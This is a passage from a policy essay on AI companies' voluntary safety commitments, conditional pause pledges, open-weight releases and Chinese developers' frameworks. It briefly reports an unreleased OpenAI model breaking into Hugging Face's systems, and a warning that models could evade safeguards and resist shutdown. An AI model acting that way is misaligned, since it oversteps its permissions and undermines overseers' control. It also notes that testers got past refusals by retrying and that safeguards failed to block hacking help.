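Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to test its models, and checked them against what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, while the average company satisfied 16.

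| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Joined in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Joined in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

Early signatories scored much higher than later ones, but the two groups differed in more than when they signed. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, signed in July 2023. The only other company in that first group was Inflection, which scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September. Forum membership therefore fits the scores better than signing date does, though one company is too little evidence to be sure.

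Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. A company that trains few models of its own has little reason to publish a plan for protecting them from theft, and it loses points for not having one. But the scoring sometimes favoured such companies. Fourteen of the 16 got full credit for marking AI-generated images and audio, although only eight made models that produce any.

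A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove a breach. Still, companies seem to be most reliable at keeping promises to do what they would have wanted to do anyway. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information privately with the government, which does not attract customers.

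The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The list had hardly changed since March 2025, when METR also named Nvidia as missing and xAI had published only a draft.

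The date a company joined the commitments explains little about whether it published a framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, ten of which had published one by December 2025. Two of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia, had also done so.

At least two of the eight were still missing in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Five of the nine companies in the index had frameworks, and all five updated them as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached.

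Small companies are not the main ones failing to keep their commitments. Apple had the lowest score on the White House commitments, and IBM and Samsung did not fully deliver on the Seoul ones, while Magic, a small start-up, published a framework. Being new doesn't explain the failures well either, since Anthropic is far younger than IBM but scored 80% to IBM's 53%.

Whether a company develops frontier models better fits the pattern of who published. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published Seoul frameworks, but only six of the other fourteen signatories had. Inflection also fits the pattern. It signed early, but in 2024 it lost most of its staff to Microsoft and stopped competing at the frontier. A company far from the frontier has less danger to describe, and governments and journalists pay less attention to what it omits.

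The Forum may also help, because it publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. But the companies that chose to join may already have taken safety seriously, so the scores do not show how much difference membership makes.

Counting frameworks also overstates compliance, because a company can publish one that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. When a commitment is that vague, people can dispute whether it was broken, as they could with the newcomer's "sixty days" in the cloth town, so fewer of them will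 act on news of a breach.

### xAI as a new lab

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it was competing with the leading developers. It is therefore a better test of how a new lab behaves than companies that are old or far from the frontier.

In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. TechCrunch reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a card in August. This looks like reputation-based enforcement, since people with no authority over xAI publicised a breach and the company corrected it within weeks. But the public was already using the model by then. European rules for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect the same month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The company may have been responding to the rules as much as to its critics.

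The final version of xAI's safety framework also dates from that August. According to METR, it included conditions for halting the deployment of a model but none for halting development. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere and Naver also lacked conditions for halting development, so the omission was not limited to new labs.

xAI became more open than most established labs about its system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's answers. Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt led it to censor political content in February 2025 and to make racially charged statements in May. In response, xAI published its system prompts and promised to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none of theirs.

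The institute's reviewers were much less impressed by the rest of xAI's record. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, the company fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found that no procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and that nobody had clear authority to make them. Publishing a framework with these gaps satisfies the norm that labs should publish one, but such a framework can do little to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

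The grade is weaker evidence than these specific findings, partly because it also reflects harms outside the four norms, such as reports that people used Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades also rest largely on public information, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

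xAI may have lost some customers and recruits because of its poor record, but it kept its place among the leading companies. Less than three months after the index appeared, it signed the White House accord alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. A diamond dealer with a similar reputation would have struggled to find a sponsor. Admitting xAI may have been sensible, because excluding it would have left a frontier developer outside the accord. But a company that can expect an invitation whatever it does has little reason to protect its reputation.

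### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise that its maker will keep only while enough others keep theirs. OpenAI made one in April 2025, when it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

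These conditions make the clause narrower than it first appears. A small company that never publishes a framework would not trigger it, and OpenAI could not use it in secret without breaking its word. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

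The clause may not last in this form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets its legal duties but leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, in which each company would do better if all held back but loses by holding back alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic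 has kept revising the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4. In July 2026, after three of those revisions, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to restore the promise to pause.

In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that all four companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

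There is a serious case for conditional promises. If one careful lab stops for six months while four others carry on, the public faces almost the same danger, and the careful lab has less money and influence when it returns. A company also misleads people if it makes an absolute promise that it expects to break under pressure. With a conditional promise, people at least know when to stop relying on it.

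But conditional promises are a poor way to punish a breach. Wholesalers who refuse to supply a defaulter harm him, whereas an incumbent that relaxes its safeguards because an entrant has none mostly harms the public. The entrant may lose a competitive advantage, which could deter it slightly, but it doesn't lose suppliers or customers as a defaulter would. Relaxing safeguards in response resembles Kandori's contagion, which deters a cheat only if he expects to suffer from the breakdown himself.

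Zhang and colleagues also quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" once Anthropic gave up clear-cut thresholds. A company will notice when it reaches a fixed line at which it must stop, but if it instead weighs its rivals' behaviour each time, it may accept a little more risk with every release.

### How two entrants can do more damage than one

Once several companies make conditional promises, one company's breach may set off others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this works in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people includes one who will riot unprompted, one who will join after seeing one rioter, one who will join after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first rioter remains alone, although the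 two crowds are almost identical.

Suppose ten established AI developers all keep a safety norm, but each will stop if the share of all developers breaking it exceeds a certain limit. The least tolerant developer's limit is 10%, the next one's is 20%, and so on up to 100%. These limits are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

If one entrant ignores the norm, 1 developer in 11 is breaking it, or 9%, and no incumbent reacts. If two entrants ignore it, the share is 2 in 12, or 17%. The incumbent with a 10% limit then abandons the norm, which raises the share to 25%. The incumbent with a 20% limit does the same, which raises the share to 33%, and those with limits of 30% and 40% follow. Half of all developers are now breaking the norm. The next incumbent tolerates exactly that much, so the process stops.

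| Entrants that ignore the norm | Share breaking it at first | Incumbents that drop out | Share breaking it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 6 | 69% |
| 4 | 29% | 7 | 79% |

The second entrant behaved no worse than the first, but an observer who saw only the second might blame it for the whole collapse, while one who saw only the first would conclude that the norm was robust.

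A single unconditional promise can have an equally large effect. If the incumbent with the 10% limit kept the norm whatever its rivals did, the two entrants would still make up only 17% of developers and nobody else would drop out, so its promise would protect the norm at three other companies. This may be why one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

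Real companies consider more than the number of others that comply. By the end of 2025, 40% of the Seoul signatories had failed to publish a proper framework, yet the leading developers kept publishing theirs. They probably paid little attention to IBM or Samsung, which were not competing with them to build the most capable model. OpenAI's clause covers only high-risk systems released by frontier developers, and one such release could be enough to trigger it. A single strong entrant may therefore affect the established labs' commitments more than eight weak ones would.

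Companies also react to what they believe about their rivals, and breaches are hard to observe. A lab that tests its models thoroughly but says nothing about it can look like one that does no testing. In the example with one entrant, suppose the other companies wrongly believed that an incumbent had stopped complying. They would think 2 of the 11 developers (18%) were breaking the norm, and the strictest company would stop complying. The apparent number would then be 3 of 11 (27%), and the company with the 20% limit would stop too.

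### Competition among the incumbents

New labs may not have caused the retreat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI compete with each other, and each might have loosened its promises for that reason even if no company had entered the field since 2023. The collective action problem that Anthropic cited exists even among four companies.

In the model, incumbents can do more damage than entrants. If nobody new arrives, but the two incumbents with limits of 90% and 100% loosen their safeguards to release a product sooner, 20% of the developers are breaking the norm. The strictest incumbent then drops out, which raises the share to 30%, and the next raises it to 40%. At every step the share exceeds the next company's limit, until all ten have dropped out. Two entrants caused only four incumbents to drop out. An incumbent that defects raises the share more than an entrant does because it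 also reduces the number of companies keeping the norm.

The timing does not show which explanation is right. OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals three months before xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, so that release cannot have prompted the clause. But xAI had released earlier models, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released a strong open-weight model that January. OpenAI referred to "another frontier AI developer", which could mean an established rival or a new one.

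The companies weakened their promise to stop, which is expensive to keep, but made their published frameworks fuller. This is better evidence of why they changed than the timing is. Meta even rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index as it retreated from its pledge to pause. If bad examples from new labs had been eroding safety norms in general, established companies should also have started to publish less. The pattern fits better with companies dropping their most expensive promises under commercial pressure and improving the documents that the law was about to require.

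SB 53 may also have contributed to the retreat. A developer that must follow its published framework has a reason to remove any promise it might not keep. Before the law, breaking a promise to pause would have hurt a company's reputation, but now it could also cost the company money. This is an inference from the incentives, and Anthropic gave a different reason. If the inference is right, a law meant to strengthen the norm has made companies more cautious about what they promise.

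The companies' decisions about particular models would be better evidence. If new labs are the main cause, established labs are likely to relax safeguards soon after a new lab releases a comparable model without them, and mostly in the fields where that lab competes. If established labs are reacting to one another, they are likely to relax safeguards after each other's releases, even when the new labs have fallen behind. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly would help distinguish these explanations, but only if other companies made and kept the same promise.

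### Attempts at repair in 2026

By mid-2026, companies that had weakened their own pledges to pause were endorsing a pause for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that each statement depended on strict conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

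In the threshold model, these companies have a limit of 0%. If every company waits until all the others comply, none will start. With the ten invented limits, a norm could recover even after every company had stopped keeping it. The incumbent with a limit of 100% would comply alone, the one with a limit of 90% would follow, and so on down to the strictest. A norm can therefore recover only if at least one company is willing to act by itself and others don't insist on unanimity.

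OpenAI acted alone that August, though in response to its own problems. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. The company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and did not wait for its competitors to stop. The break-in had exposed OpenAI to criticism and legal risk that its competitors did not face, so its pause is weak evidence of what a company would do for the sake of a shared norm.

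In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

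The replies suggest that a first move can attract followers when it requires fairly little sacrifice. A company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy but can still release its models on schedule. Slowing down could make it lose the lead, and Anthropic made that step conditional on coordination. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier, because companies would know more about whether their rivals were keeping it.

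The White House accord followed within weeks and likewise relies on checking. On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX attended in xAI's place. The companies agreed to the following:

- By 31 December 2026, they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce internal controls.
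- By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, they would "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

These milestones are more precise than most of the promises of 2023. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to tell how good the audit is. The accord does not specify what the auditors must test, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the accord's controls are. The accord also does not appear to cover the wider industry, so a new lab that stays outside it could put the same pressure on the signatories as before.

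The government may supply some of the missing penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. If it treated broken safety promises as deception, breaking even a voluntary one could have legal consequences. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies not to use safety as an argument for rules that protect them from competition. A new lab could raise the same objection to an auditing standard written by six incumbents, particularly if it cannot afford the audits. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report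 is due at about the time the signatories' boards should be doing their first reviews.

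## AI developers that publish weights or work outside the United States

When critics complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the company added one within weeks. A developer that only sells access to a model can correct itself like this or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download and run, it gives up that control. Publishing weights and working outside the United States weaken norms in different ways, although many of the strongest models with published weights come from Chinese companies. A developer that breaches a norm by publishing weights can't undo the breach, wherever it is based. American labs find it harder to judge and sanction a developer in another country, even one that doesn't publish weights.

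| | Weights published | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Muse Glimmer | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Meta's Muse Spark |
| China | DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 | Alibaba's newest flagship Qwen |
| France | Many of Mistral's models | Some of Mistral's models |

Some companies also change their release policy or publish the weights of only some models. Meta was once a leader in open release with its Llama models, but since April 2026 it has offered Muse Spark only through its own services. Alibaba tends to publish the weights of its smaller models but not its largest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-235B as open and the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's interface. A rule covering only open-weight models would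 therefore miss Alibaba's best model, while open models from American companies, such as Google's Gemma, would fall outside a rule covering only Chinese companies.

### What publication makes permanent

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix its safeguards when someone gets around them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes weights. Users can share copies and run them where nobody can monitor their use. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

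DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can make it take them back, whereas a medieval court could make a debtor repay. If the model is dangerous, customers or regulators might still punish the company, which could deter its next release and warn other developers, but the people who downloaded the model keep it. The threat of punishment therefore has to deter the developer before the release, and it does little to restrain one that has not foreseen the harm.

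Open weights also give users an alternative, so a hacker banned by Anthropic can download a model that nobody can take away from him. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Law-abiding customers, too, can switch to open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Open models may also be far cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. A closed lab that imposes an inconvenient safeguard can therefore lose business to an open model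 even if every other closed lab imposes the same one.

### How long a head start lasts

Withholding a dangerous model still helps if open-weight developers need months to match it. Researchers estimate this lag by counting the months between the release of a new open model and the releases of earlier closed models that performed about as well.

| Date of estimate | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
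|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it ran fewer of them. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release.

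These figures do not form a single trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's findings, gives a longer lag for hacking in October 2026 than AISI's lower figure in July, but the two organisations used different tests. All the estimates also describe past gaps. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its July estimate does not show how long open models would take to match them.

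The lag of Chinese models may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could reach as much as nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips, and closed labs have tried to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Several Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. If it does depend on distillation, withholding a closed model from the public has the further benefit of preventing competitors from training on its output.

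The benefit of a few months' lead depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a closed lab discovers that its new model can break into a program that many hospitals use. It warns the program's maker in January and releases the model in March. If open models are four months behind, one with the same ability appears in July. If the maker issues a fix immediately and hospitals install it at a steady rate over eight months, three-quarters of them will have it by July, compared with half if the lab had given no warning before the release.

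Published security fixes can also help attackers. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. The delay between writing a fix and installing it may therefore matter as much as the gap between closed and open models.

A lag of a few months helps less when preparation takes years, as it might for a new vaccine. AISI warns against applying its figures beyond hacking, and the lag for help with biological weapons could be longer or shorter.

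### Norms that a single breach defeats

If the purpose of a norm is to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, every developer that has the capability must keep the norm. Suppose there are n such developers, and each independently keeps it for a year with probability r. The chance that all of them do is

P(all keep it) = rⁿ

The table compares this with a norm of publishing system cards, using r = 0.95 for both. That figure is invented because nobody has measured the real one.

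| Developers | Chance that all withhold dangerous weights | Average number that publish system cards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 19 |

A breach of the norm of withholding becomes more likely as more developers join, even though the newcomers are as reliable as everyone else. It also becomes more likely over time. Ten developers have a 60% chance of getting through one year without a breach, but only a 36% chance for two years. For twenty developers to have a 95% chance of getting through one year, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

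System cards depend much less on every developer taking part. Each card describes one model, so if one company in twenty publishes nothing, the public can still read the other nineteen companies' cards. Warning software makers about weaknesses works the same way, since each warning can prevent some attacks whatever other developers do.

An unreliable developer matters most when a single breach is enough to defeat the norm. If nine developers are 99% reliable and the tenth is 50% reliable, the chance that all ten withhold is 0.46. Making the other nine perfectly reliable would raise it only to 0.50, while making the tenth 90% reliable would raise it to 0.82. American labs that want this norm to last should therefore care more about persuading the least committed capable developer, wherever it is based, than about making their own promises more reliable.

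The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which is unrealistic. A Chinese export ban, for example, would restrain DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai at the same time. In the extreme case where all ten developers always act alike, the chance that all withhold a dangerous model is 0.95 instead of 0.60. This helps because one release of such a model may do nearly as much damage as ten. For system cards, acting alike would leave the average at 9.5 but raise the chance of getting none to 5%.

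When developers compete, a lab that expects a rival to publish soon gains less safety by waiting and may want the credit for publishing first, so r falls for everyone. After the first release, other developers can argue that withholding similar models no longer protects anybody. They may be right about models at that level of capability, but a norm against publishing the next, more dangerous model could still survive.

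The number of developers that can build a model with a particular capability also grows over time. Perhaps three can when the capability first appears, but others catch up over the following months. A norm of withholding that capability therefore becomes harder to maintain, even if no new company enters the industry.

### What Chinese developers had promised by 2025

In late 2025, eight signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no proper safety framework. They included all three Chinese companies that had signed, 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Zhang and colleagues point out that the failure was not limited to China, since the other five companies were not Chinese.

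In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed shared safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to assess models for safety before making them public, to keep testing them afterwards and to fix weaknesses promptly. A July 2025 update, which five more companies signed, included a request for signatories to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". Unlike the Seoul pledge, the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote do not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop.

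The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a more precise proposal, a model framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict a model's release or further development. The lines cover hacking, biological threats and loss of human control, much as American frameworks do.

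Chinese law was stricter than American law in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to register certain public AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before launching them. The assessment covers discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security failures, although later official guidance also discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

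The rules were also better suited to services inside China than to weights that foreigners download. Early in 2026, officials quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies. A government can impose such restrictions in its own institutions but not on copies on computers abroad. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source AI as a pillar of Chinese regulation.

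Developers published little evidence that they were testing for the most serious dangers. Only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private. An October 2026 SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. The percentage could make the companies look worse than they are if many of the 857 are minor versions of models already tested.

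These developers' norms emphasised different dangers and audiences. A Chinese company could satisfy a regulator by showing that its chatbot produced acceptable content, while an American researcher wanted a public report on whether it could help build a weapon. This resembles the disagreement over "sixty days" in the cloth town, except that the Seoul signatories had agreed to the same written promise. A missing framework was therefore a breach for those three companies, but a difference in standards for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. Foreign labs could easily mistake that difference for a breach, especially when a company shared its test results only with its own government.

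### A change of direction in 2026

By the end of 2026, Chinese developers were restricting some of their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, but this is weaker evidence of a change because it had already withheld those of Qwen3-Max in September 2025.

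DeepSeek went furthest on paper. In December it published a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. The company assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its testers must switch off the safeguards that protect its online service, because people who download a model will not have them. The results place the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk:

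| Tier | How the model compares with others in that field | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis of DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

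刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek needs approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people to release weights in the upper two tiers. The members come from inside the company, though the company can invite outside experts when necessary. The safety evidence for L3 is an internal document, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

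The tiers also move when other companies publish models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on hacking and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 falls into L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model drops into L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. A good argument for this is that a model that scores 65 adds little danger once everyone can download a better one. But it makes DeepSeek's caution depend partly on what other companies publish, and several companies taking small steps could steadily raise what each may publish without extra checks.

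L3 may rarely apply to hacking while open models remain months behind. For now, the policy probably mainly affects L2 models, which would set a new record for open weights. If DeepSeek defines the red lines clearly and respects them, they should limit those models regardless of what rivals do. Yicai questions in its report whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

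Pressure from Beijing could explain much of this change. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft would also let the government restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. A security analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees advanced hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, it might stop companies from publishing models with that ability to keep the advantage, which would incidentally make foreigners safer.

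The reported draft does not fully explain DeepSeek's policy, which also covers biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control had become an official concern by September, when, according to Actualno, a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models could evade safeguards and resist shutdown.

The Chinese government has not decided how tightly to regulate open-weight models. In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts had warned that tighter regulation might be imminent. Nine days later, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, and some observers concluded that the government had decided in favour of open weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi demanded security and control in the same speech. He expects the government to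 keep insisting on openness as well as security and control, as it has for years, without having decided how to balance them.

### What connects the two communities

Medieval towns could hold each other's merchants to account partly because their courts investigated the same contracts. AI developers in China and America have fewer formal connections, but they read each other's research and sometimes employ the same people. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs initially built their models on Meta's Llama. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. In November he warned that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

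Scientists also write assessments together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, two of its senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one of its writers works at Concordia AI. The report makes no policy recommendations and cannot discipline a company, but it can give researchers in both countries a common account of the risks, which makes it harder to dismiss a complaint as foreign prejudice.

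Written standards show more clearly that ideas cross the border. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers identifies four types of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy uses almost exactly the same four, and the company acknowledges that its red lines draw on an emerging international discussion. Zhang and colleagues cite research that finds the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are converging with American and British ones. Developers that use the same categories may still set very different limits, but they can see where they disagree.

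In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a longer-term dialogue, Axios reported. The channel could support in-group policing, since each government has far more power over its own companies than over foreign ones. If a Chinese model caused harm in America, American officials could pass the evidence to Beijing and leave it to deal with the developer. Chinese officials could do the same if an American model caused harm in China.

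But each government would also have a reason to protect its own developers. Dixit's local monitors face the same temptation, but a central office can catch them, and no such office oversees governments. A report about a cyberattack could reveal how a country defends itself, and the accused government might suspect that the accusation was meant to hold back a competitor. A channel for governments to report incidents to each other would be more useful for accidents that both sides want to contain than for deciding which company deserves punishment.

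Other policies divide the communities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American response that combines technical barriers to distillation, restrictions on government purchases and support for domestic open models. Unlike barriers to distillation, which respond to something a developer does, a ban on buying Chinese models responds to where the developer is based. If a company faces the same ban whether or not it tests its models, the ban gives it no reason to test them.

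Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier also treats China mainly as a rival. He argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough, and that people who fear losing may always want a bigger one, even when tests consistently show Chinese models months behind. She objects to using the race as an endless excuse, but that doesn't make the lead irrelevant.

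A lead gives American labs some room to act alone. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. That delay, about two months, is shorter than every estimate in the table of lags. A one-year pause would be longer than all of them and would need some restraint from Chinese developers too.

### The case for publishing weights

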